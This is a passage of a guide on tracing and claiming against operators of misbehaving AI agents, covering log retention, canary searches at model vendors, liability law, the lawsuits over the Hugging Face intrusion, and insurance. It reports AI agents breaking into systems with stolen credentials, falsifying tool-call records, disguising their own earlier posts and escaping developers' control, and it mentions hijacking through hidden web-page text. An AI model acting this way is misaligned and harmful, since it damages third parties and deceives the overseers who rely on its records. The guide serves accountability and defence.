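Outsiders may have copies of things the service has lost. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored their tools and stolen files. The company's monitoring software listed 544 items there and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times cover eight and a half hours of an intrusion that lasted about 108, so the collection gives a detailed record of only one evening. Web archives, search engines and companies that mirror software packages can hold similar material. A service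 should ask for this material early, before it is deleted.

### How long to keep logs

The notice about the Medicare access came 84 days afterwards. If the logs were kept for 90 days, that would have left six days to save the entries. In that time, half of which could fall on a long weekend, somebody would have to read the notice, work out which system it concerns, find the person who can stop the automatic deletion and persuade them to act.

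RubyGems' users learned who was responsible 123 days after the main flood began. If the registry had kept logs for 90 days, those from the first day would have been deleted 33 days earlier. The packages remained available because they were public, but a log of who connected from which address usually has no public copy. If logs had been kept for 180 days, the first day's logs would have remained available for another 57 days in this case and 96 in the Medicare case.

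Each company in the chain also deletes records on its own schedule. The booking service may keep logs for a year and find the hosting company's name on day 40, but if the hosting company deletes connection records after 30 days, the booking service can't learn who rented the server. Requests to preserve records should therefore go out on the first day.

Keeping logs for longer need not be expensive. Suppose the booking service receives a million requests a day and stores two kilobytes for each. A year of logs takes up 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If only 5% of requests change anything, the service could keep all its logs for 90 days and the logs of changes for a year. A year of changes would take up about 37 gigabytes. But the Medicare case involved access to a portal, and a log of changes may omit an agent that only reads. Services that hold medical or financial records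 should therefore keep a log of who viewed them for as long as they keep the log of changes.

Logs contain addresses, account names and sometimes guests' travel plans. A European service needs a reason for keeping this personal data and a date for deleting it. It can limit the risk by letting only a few employees open logs older than 90 days and requiring an incident number each time.

### Planting a signal for the model vendor to find

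Chocron and colleagues propose linking the booking service's logs to the vendor's using a canary, a planted signal that the agent reads and passes on to its model. The vendor then finds the canary in its own logs, next to the account that paid for the session.

Their protocol has four steps:

1. **Inject.** An authorised body puts one or more signals into content that the agent is about to read. This body could be the police, a platform's abuse team, an infrastructure provider or another accountable organisation that acts for the victim.
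2. **Request.** The body notes when the agent read the content and adds a margin on each side for delays and inaccurate clocks. It sends the signals and the time window to every participating vendor, and states how many signals a session must contain to count as a match.
3. **Search.** Each vendor searches the inputs of all sessions that were active in the window. It does this on its own systems, so the body that made the request doesn't see other customers' conversations.
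4. **Return.** The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or return the candidates for further investigation or legal process.

Sometimes the body can reach the agent directly, for example by answering a scam agent's messages. If the agent chooses where to go, the body has to predict where it will go next and leave the signal there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't cause an innocent session to match.

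The booking agent is easy to predict because it returns 20 times a minute. The service can plant a signal without letting the damage continue by refusing each change and putting a fresh code in the refusal, such as "Change refused, reference BK-7Q4M-19ZD". The agent will probably pass this text to its model to work out what went wrong. The code should contain no instruction, since an instruction could make a malfunctioning agent do something worse.

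#### Exact strings

Chocron and colleagues call a code like BK-7Q4M-19ZD a lexical canary. The vendor finds it by searching for that exact string. A random code that is long enough is extremely unlikely to appear in another session by chance.

In the paper's tests, a search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation, and every random identifier planted in a test website's replies, as long as nothing filtered the text before it reached the model. In practice, a voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before its main model sees it. Codes in visible text are more likely to reach the model than those in a page's hidden metadata. When another language model extracted the page's content first, the visible codes for which the paper shows results reached the main model more than 60% of the time.

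A piece of text can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough, the agent read it, and no other session in the window contains it. The booking service may therefore have planted canaries by accident. If it answered each of the 1,200 wrong changes with a unique confirmation number, the vendor could search for those numbers after the agent has stopped, provided both companies still have their logs.

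Confirmation numbers are less private than a planted code, though. A guest who receives one by e-mail might paste it into her own AI assistant to ask why her arrival date has moved, and her session would then match too. The search would probably leave her out if it covered only the few seconds after the service sent the number and looked for many numbers in one session.

#### Properties of meaning

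When rewriting would destroy a code, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries. These are properties such as the subject of a page, its layout, or the mood and habits of a person writing to the agent. They can survive a summary or a translation because the signal doesn't depend on particular words. The vendor needs trained software to detect them, either from the session's text or from the model's internal activity.

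Many ordinary conversations contain an annoyed customer, so that property alone can't identify a session, and the protocol combines several. The authorised body secretly picks *k* properties at random from a longer list, plants all of them, and asks the vendor for sessions in which the vendor's software finds at least *m*. For example, if *k* is five, one of the body's employees in a support chat with a suspected agent might write impatiently, mention a delayed train, number her points, ask questions in pairs and apologise often. If *m* is three, the vendor would return every session with at least three of these properties.

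A combination of patterns is much rarer than any one of them. If each of five patterns appears independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of conversations will contain three or more by chance. Real patterns are not independent, since impatient people may also be more likely to number their points, so the actual rate has to be measured. The researchers tried to make the odds predictable by checking each property against 500 ordinary items and dropping properties that were very rare or very common.

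Keeping the choice of properties secret also matters, because an operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which five to look for. The list for conversations has 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

### The tests and their results

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and cyberattacks. They used a language model to write 200,000 twelve-turn chats and to rewrite some of the user's messages to include the chosen patterns. They planted properties in real web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the cyberattacks, they used an agent that tried to break into fifteen practice websites in an isolated environment.

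The table gives their main results with five planted properties. The last column applies each false-match rate to 10,000 innocent sessions.

| Setting | Matches needed | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched | Unmarked items tested | False matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 | 150 |
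| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 | 360 |

A vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more signals to match, but it will then miss more of the sessions it is looking for. When the researchers required all five properties on web pages, false matches fell from 10.6% to 2.0%, and the share of marked pages found fell from 96.9% to 86.3%. Planting more signals can improve detection. When the researchers planted nine signals in a conversation and required four to match, the search found 99.4% of marked conversations.

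The cyber result is much less certain than the other two. According to the paper's appendix, only 28 sessions had five planted properties, so 96.4% means 27 of 28, and one more miss would have lowered the figure to 93%. With only 150 unmarked sessions, the measured false-match rate of 3.6% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed, which can make a result look slightly better than it would on new data.

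Some of the detector's apparent success in the web and cyber figures may also come from text length. Marked examples were longer than unmarked ones, and a longer text gives the detector more chances to find something. The researchers did not compare texts of equal length.

### Why a match doesn't prove guilt

Suppose a vendor had 10,000 sessions active in the search window, and one of them belonged to the travel company's agent. Based on the results for conversations, the search would have a 96.4% chance of including the right session, but it would also return about 150 sessions unrelated to the booking service. Someone who picked a name from the list at random would accuse an innocent customer more than 99% of the time.

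A manager or a judge could easily misread the 96.4%. It is the chance that the search finds a marked session, not the chance that a session it finds is the marked one. The second figure depends on how many sessions the vendor searched. With a million active sessions, the same error rate would produce about 15,000 innocent candidates. If the booking service doesn't know which vendor to ask and sends the request to five, each with 10,000 sessions, the searches would produce about 750 innocent candidates, at least 600 of them customers of vendors that had no part in the incident.

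Narrowing the time window helps only up to a point, because the vendor still has to search every session running at that moment. It can help more to search twice, with the authorised body planting a new random set of signals ten minutes later and asking which accounts match both times. If false matches were purely random, only about two of the 150 innocent candidates would match again, and the right account would have a 93% chance of matching twice. The number of innocent accounts that match twice could be higher, because some may match repeatedly due to the way their users write.

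The vendor can also compare the candidate sessions with the booking service's log, which records the second at which each change arrived. If one session contains commands to change the same reservations at the same times, the vendor has found the agent. The vendor should make this comparison before anyone suspends an account. An employee who opens all 151 sessions will read the private conversations of 150 uninvolved customers, so software could first check which sessions mention the booking service, and staff could open only those.

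If the operator is careless, as the travel company probably is, an exact code makes most of this work unnecessary. The vendor should search for the code first and check properties of meaning only if it doesn't find one.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing doesn't clear a vendor's customers, because the vendor may no longer have the records. Some vendors may delete inputs quickly or agree with business customers not to keep them. If detection relied on the model's internal activity, the request would have to come even sooner, because the vendor would store that data only briefly.

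The agent may also never have passed the signal to its model. A script the agent wrote earlier can receive thousands of refusals without the model reading any of them. Once the incident is over, the service can't plant anything new and has to rely on whatever unique text it sent at the time.

The search can't find agents that run entirely on an operator's own hardware, but it can find some that use open models, because many operators pay a company to host the model. Chocron and colleagues include these hosting companies among the vendors that could search their logs. If a hosting company sells through a reseller, its search may identify only the reseller's account, and the reseller would then have to search its own records.

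An operator determined to avoid detection can lower the chance of a match, but in the tests doing so often made the agent worse at its task or forced it to discard a large share of ordinary material.

It is also unclear how well the method would work at a real vendor. The tests used synthetic conversations, isolated practice websites and agents running on fairly small models. Real sessions can last for hours, mix several languages and contain whole documents. The code and most of the data are public, so a vendor could measure its own false-match rate on stored sessions before accepting any requests.

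A correct match identifies an account, which may not belong to the person responsible. Somebody could have stolen the travel company's key to the vendor's model. If hidden text on a web page hijacked the agent, the search will correctly find the travel company's account, but whoever wrote that text caused the harm. The vendor should ask the account holder about both possibilities.

### Who may request a search

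A service that could search a vendor's logs at will would have a powerful surveillance tool. Somebody could put a unique phrase on a web page about union organising and ask the vendor which accounts had read it. The same search that traces a faulty agent would return everyone whose assistant had opened the page. A company could use the same method to find out which competitors were studying its prices.

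Chocron and colleagues would therefore have vendors accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason. Vendors would check each body's identity, limit how many requests it can make and keep a record for auditors. They would also review each match through their abuse-response or legal process before acting on it. These rules are a sensible start, but the paper doesn't settle who would authorise a body or what would count as a legitimate reason.

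For the booking service, a request could require:

- log entries that show the harm and connect it to the agent that received the signal
- confirmation that the service sent the signal only to that agent and did not post it on a public page
- a time window of minutes, with an explanation if it needs to be longer
- a named person who is responsible for the request

A small service could ask its national cyber response team or its hosting company to make the request, much as a shop asks the police to trace a number plate. It shouldn't have to become an authorised body itself. The authorised body would need to answer quickly, because the agent may not come back to read a second signal.

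#### Protecting the account holder

The vendor's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. If a search leaves three likely accounts, the vendor can ask all three holders whether their agents are changing hotel reservations, which takes two innocent customers a few minutes to answer. Suspending all three could stop two innocent businesses from working, so the vendor should find matching reservation changes in a session before suspending an account. In an emergency, such as an agent cancelling hospital appointments, a brief suspension on weaker evidence may be justified if a person reviews it within the hour.

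Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to keep a request secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense while an investigator suspects deliberate abuse, but it would be counterproductive for the travel company, which could stop its agent if it knew. A vendor could notify the account holder by default and delay the notice only when the authorised body gives a reason and an end date. The notice should include enough detail for the holder to contest the match, such as the time of the session and the actions the service complained about.

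The booking service usually doesn't need the account holder's name to end the incident. The vendor can forward the report and confirm that the account holder has received it, much like the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest. If the service wants compensation and the account holder won't come forward, it may have to ask a court to order the vendor to disclose the name.

#### When the vendor is the operator

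The protocol depends on the vendor searching honestly. In the Hugging Face incident, the vendor, OpenAI, was also the operator, so a match would have identified one of its own research teams. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face when it found the stolen credentials, but a company investigating itself has a reason to search less thoroughly or to interpret a weak match in its own favour. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by planting test signals at random in the company's own agent runs and checking whether the company reports them. The searches would also have to cover internal test systems, which a log of paying customers' sessions might omit.

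#### Adoption

No vendor is known to have adopted the protocol. Chocron and colleagues write that victims, platforms and vendors all lack a technical way to link an agent's behavior to its operator. A service therefore can't demand a canary search today, and a vendor that receives such a request may have no procedure for it.

The booking service can still make a voluntary search easier. It can put a unique reference in every reply to an automated request, record when it sent each one, and quote 20 of them in its complaint to the vendor. If the vendor's abuse team can search its logs for text, it could then find the session without new technology.

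## Claiming against an identified operator

Once the booking service knows that the travel company ran the agent, it can bill the company for the repairs. Repairing 1,300 wrong changes at three minutes each takes 65 hours, which costs €1,950 at €30 an hour. If the travel company refuses to pay, the service has several legal routes. The table assumes that the agent used a valid account and that nobody at the travel company wanted the wrong changes.

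| Route | What the service has to prove | Where the claim is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of use | The terms bound the operator, the agent broke them, and this caused the loss | Only the traveller accepted the terms |
| Negligence | The operator owed the service a duty of care and breached it, causing a loss the law recognises | Many courts don't compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
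| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 | The account was valid, and no person intended the harm |
| EU product liability | A defective product injured someone or damaged private property or data | The booking service is a company |
| Complaint to a regulator | The operator broke a law that the regulator enforces | Any penalty usually goes to the state |

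The details vary between countries, and a lawyer may cost more than €1,950. If the two companies are in different EU countries, the service can probably use the European Small Claims Procedure. It handles claims of up to €5,000, mostly in writing, and doesn't require a lawyer.

### Breach of terms of use

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, breach of contract may be the most immediate claim when an agent violates a platform's terms. GitHub reportedly confirmed such a violation in the UK AI Security Institute's case. A contract claim suits the booking service because it usually wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless or meant harm.

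The travel company can't escape the contract just because no employee was watching when its agent clicked "I agree". Nearly every US state has a law that lets software form a binding contract without human review, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The claim against the company is weaker if only a traveller accepted the terms, and the traveller may have asked for just a single change.

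The travel company can also dispute the amount. It found no matching customer request for 1,260 of the changes, so the other 40 may have been correct, which would reduce the bill to €1,890. It could also argue that the service noticed the problem at 09:40 and should have blocked the account at 09:42, which would have prevented 460 changes and saved 23 hours of work, worth €690. A court may think a two-minute response is a lot to expect from a small company, but a service that waited until the next day would find it harder to recover the full cost.

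The service should prove the breach from its own records. In the AI Security Institute's case, the agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless after a person challenged its code.

### Negligence

Without a contract, the service can argue that the travel company was careless. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion among legal and technology experts in Washington, lists the usual elements of such a claim: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury.

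The travel company may reply that nobody could have predicted that its agent would confuse two date formats. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defence fails, citing cases from several countries in which the defendant had to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In their view, deployers ought to know about such harm because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. This argument gets stronger as more incidents are publicly reported.

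The service must also show that the travel company neglected a reasonable precaution. Under a formula from the US judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the monthly chance of a €1,950 incident without a limit on hourly changes is 2%, the expected loss is €39 a month. If the limit would cost the travel company €20 a month, the company should have set it. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same factors.

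The kind of loss is the bigger obstacle. The service lost only staff time, and the agent didn't injure anyone or break a machine. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate this "pure economic loss" unless the parties had a contract or another special relationship, partly because one accident can cost many strangers money. The service could argue that the agent damaged its property by corrupting its records, but courts differ on whether data counts as property. A patient who became seriously ill because an agent cancelled her appointment wouldn't face this problem.

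### Can an operator blame its agent?

The travel company might say the agent acted on its own. Lawyers usually cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, against this defence. The airline's website chatbot told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline then refused it. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$650 in damages.

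The decision concerned a customer who relied on wrong information from the company he was dealing with. It doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't have to consider a claim by an outsider whose records an agent had altered. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. That seems likely on the narrow question of whether a company can shift the blame to its software, but the booking service would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

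Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

### Hacking laws and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue if they have lost at least $5,000, or in a few other situations such as physical injury. If the booking service were American and paid its staff $30 an hour, the 65 hours of repairs would cost $1,950. Repairs alone would have reached $5,000 if the agent had run for about two hours and 47 minutes, but the cost of investigating the incident also counts toward the $5,000.

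Using a valid account also weakens a hacking claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose, so making wrong changes through a valid account probably isn't hacking. The agents at Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so a claim by Hugging Face wouldn't have this weakness.

A claim by Hugging Face would still have to address intent. The law doesn't recognise an agent as having its own intentions, so a court has to consider what the people and companies around it intended. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeal court treated the customer as the person who accessed the store, which makes sense when the customer wants the agent to go there. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright notes that these laws generally require intentional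 or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

A company can acquire that knowledge during an incident. If the travel company reads the 09:50 report and leaves the agent running until noon, it can hardly claim it didn't know what was happening during the last two hours. This is another reason to send a dated report even if the service has already blocked the agent.

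It is less clear how specific the knowledge must be. OpenAI knew by 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken over an internal server, and it resumed the tests two days later. A court could decide that this is enough because the company knowingly ran agents that break into computers, or it could require proof that the company knew they would break into someone else's.

The federal act also protects developers by ruling out civil claims for negligent design of software. California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, has no $5,000 minimum and lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But it also generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

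### EU product liability

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still cover an agent sold in 2025. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale, as Blycha and colleagues note.

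Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. The booking service can't claim, because it is a company and its reservations are business data. Its guests are natural persons, but the directive doesn't cover financial losses like the price of a lost hotel night. Someone whose AI agent deleted her family photos would have a better case.

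She would claim against the manufacturer, which is usually the company that developed the agent or a faulty component such as the model. An operator that only runs another company's product isn't the manufacturer.

In 2025, a US federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, according to Dickinson Wright. The ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable. The proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

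### Operator, business customer and model vendor

Several companies may have contributed to the same mistake. For example, a hotel chain might rent a booking agent from a software company, which pays a vendor for the model. The hotel chain chooses the task and supplies the credentials, the software company writes the agent's instructions, and the vendor trains the model. Their contracts determine how they share the cost among themselves.

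Vendors write these contracts to limit what they pay. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated terms as making the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. A customer would need to read the whole clause to know whether it covers defects in the vendor's own software and whether the customer must also reimburse the vendor for other people's claims.

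Suppose the travel company pays its vendor €500 a month, and the agent causes €50,000 of damage at another service. If that service wins its case, the travel company owes €50,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at twelve months of fees, the travel company can recover at most €6,000 from it, even if the model caused the whole problem.

The service never agreed to the cap or to the words "solely responsible", so neither limits what it can claim from the vendor. It still needs its own legal grounds, such as negligence, and the vendor will argue that the operator chose the agent's tools and permissions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied an employer's AI hiring software. The applicant was not a party to the contract between those companies, but discrimination law gave him grounds that a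 harmed service may not have.

A vendor that has to pay the service may be able to reclaim the money from the travel company under their contract. If the travel company is bankrupt, the vendor bears the loss. A service with a large claim should therefore consider suing both.

### Regulators and the 2026 lawsuits

A regulator can demand documents that a harmed service has no power to obtain. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. This suggests that some affected services may learn more from the state's case than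 from OpenAI's public statements, though 80 losses of control doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating through unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

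The state wants court-ordered changes, the return of money acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count more violations, but the penalties would still go to the public treasury, not to Hugging Face. No court had ruled on the allegations when these articles appeared.

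#### The LASST suit

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory. LASST says that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused its agents to access them, in violation of section 502. It cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But that section only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

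LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, so it has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and may argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

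LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents, but isn't asking for damages. Its founder said the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. None of the accounts of these two cases mentions a settlement with Hugging Face or any payment to it.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the intrusion. The suit concerns the marketing and risks of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 28 September the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

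The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith reports that a former commission official told a panel that "they're coming for your company", not for the model.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026 to deal with the problem of intent. It would change the law in three ways, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

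- An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

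The word "recklessly" could be difficult to apply because in this summary it describes the agent, and courts have no settled test for whether software was reckless. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could apply that version more easily, for instance by asking whether the company had ignored earlier alerts.

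The rule for developers would be a larger change, because the current act excludes claims over negligent software design. Almost any model that writes good code can also find weaknesses in it, so most developers would have reason to know that their agents could hack. Cases would then depend on whether the developers' safeguards were reasonable. This would be difficult for developers of openly available models, because users can remove safeguards after downloading a model.

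Hawley mainly argues that companies will take more care if they have to pay for the damage. Murphy adds that executives should face prison. Their supporters can also argue that the alternative is weak. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Richard Blumenthal, at a hearing on 30 September, dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable.

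Opponents say heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website RedState, also compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal directs an agent to break in, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where the developer was running the agent and no criminal was directing it. Some participants in the Washington panel raised a better objection, warning against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

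The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its overview. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the senators have to introduce it again. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and RedState thought any such bill was unlikely to pass this late in the term.

Even if the bill became law, it would probably not help the booking service, because it deals with hacking. The travel company's agent used a valid account to do things the account allowed, but did them badly.

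### Insurance

Winning a claim is of little use if the travel company can't pay. Its ordinary liability insurance may not help, because such policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and standard US wording doesn't count electronic data as physical property. The insurance therefore might not cover the wrong reservations, even if the policy doesn't mention AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI.

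If the booking service makes insurance a condition of access, it should require a policy that covers financial losses the operator's AI agents cause to other companies, and ask to see the exclusions. It should also check its own cyber insurance, which may pay to restore its records. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the travel company. But for a loss of €1,950, the policy's excess (the part the booking service pays itself) may be larger than the claim.

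The panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers the US nuclear industry. The experts noted that AI risks are hard to price because they change quickly and companies' systems may share weaknesses. For example, an insurer covering 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of causing €50,000 of damage in a year, would expect ten claims totalling €500,000 and could set aside enough for a bad year. But if all the operators used the same model and one fault affected them together, the insurer would have a 1% chance of owing €50 million at once.

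### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues propose a system that pays automatically when an agent breaks a specific promise. It works more like a deposit than ordinary insurance, because the money comes from the agent provider, their term for the company that develops and runs the agent.

1. **Promise.** The provider chooses a rule that software can check, such as "no more than 50 reservation changes in a session", and sets a payout, *p*. It deposits at least that much in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money according to fixed rules. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider can't quietly change them later.
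2. **Session.** Before the agent starts work, the provider registers the session and the user's payment address.
3. **Recording.** Software records each tool call, including the agent's inputs and the reported result. After each record, it signs a hash of everything so far and sends it to the user. It also puts some of these hashes on the blockchain, for example after every ten records. If anyone edits the log later, the hashes no longer match.
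4. **Challenge.** A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and pays a bond, *b*. The contract sets aside the payout.
5. **Evidence.** The provider has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and applies the rule. If the log is missing or altered, the provider loses.
6. **Payout.** If the agent broke the promise, the user receives *p* and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond.

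Hua and colleagues designed the log this way because agents may alter their own records. They cite METR and Redwood Research, who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and found agents changing what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

The researchers connected the system to two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and tried 16 challenges over 13 sessions on a public blockchain. They also tested how well the rules detected violations on three existing sets of agent tasks. The system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many misses happened because a user's permission appeared only in ordinary conversation, where a fixed rule couldn't detect it. When the researchers made the agents record such information in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

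False alarms could attract dishonest claims. If a user challenges an innocent session at random, the expected gain is 0.074*p* − 0.926*b*, where *p* is the payout and *b* is the bond. The gain is positive if the bond is less than about 8% of the payout, so deterring such claims on a €1,000 payout takes a bond of more than €80. A user could also trick the agent into breaking its promise and then collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to manipulate it.

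The system can judge only whether objective rules were followed. It also depends on the provider having installed the recorder correctly everywhere, and it doesn't cover work the agent delegates to another agent that has no recorder. If the travel company's agent started ten unrecorded sub-agents, the log might show no wrong changes.

The payout can also be too small or arrive late. It is a fixed sum, so the travel company's agent would trigger the same €1,000 whether it made 51 changes or 1,300. The contract pays claims in the order they arrive. If the reserve holds €5,000 and 20 users file valid claims on the same day, the last 15 have to wait for the provider to add more money.

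Above all, the payout goes to the user registered for the session. In the booking example, a traveller could receive €1,000 while the booking service pays for the repairs. As a condition of access, the service could require the operator to name it as the claimant for any session on its site. It could then claim against a deposit without first winning a lawsuit.

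## Recourse when no operator can be identified

The booking service can bill the travel company only because it knows who ran the agent. Suppose the agent's account was opened under a false name, its payment card was stolen, and its server belongs to a reseller that doesn't reply. The service can still limit the damage, and a court or the police may be able to help it identify the operator.

If the operator is known, one report stops the agent after 15 minutes. By then it has made 300 wrong changes, which take 15 hours to repair and cost €450, and the service can bill the operator. If the operator can't be identified, the service can block the agent's account just as quickly, but the agent returns under three new accounts in turn, and staff need 15 minutes to notice and block each one. The agent makes 1,200 wrong changes in total, which take 60 hours to repair and cost €1,800. Nobody outside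 the service helps or pays, and the agent may return the next day under a fifth account.

The limit suggested earlier, ten changes per account per hour, would have held the four accounts to 40 changes. For a loss of this size, such a limit is more useful than most of the legal steps below.

### Measures that need no name

Once the agent has come back a second time, staff should stop blocking accounts one by one. They could instead hold every change from an account less than a day old until the guest confirms it. This would delay some honest newcomers, but the agent could no longer get another 15 minutes to make changes by opening a new account.

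A platform or hosting company can remove what an agent has published without knowing who ran it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The person reporting has to explain where the content is and why it is illegal, but doesn't have to identify who wrote it. Reporting can help get a malicious package or a false accusation removed, but it doesn't help fix wrong reservations, which are on the booking service's own system.

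Banks can sometimes reverse a payment without finding the person who made it. Under EU payment rules, a customer can generally get a refund from her bank for a payment she didn't authorise if she reports it promptly and within 13 months. But if the agent used a stolen card to pay deposits to the booking service, the cardholder can have those payments reversed, and the service loses that money and still has to do the repair work.

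The service's own insurance also doesn't depend on finding the operator, but the policy may not specify whether it covers harm by agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for how insurers could cover agents, finds that most of this risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning older cyber and liability policies written and priced without agents in mind. The service should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage by an unknown party's agent and what evidence the insurer would want.

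### Legal steps to obtain a name

| Step | What the service must show | Who holds the records | Time and cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
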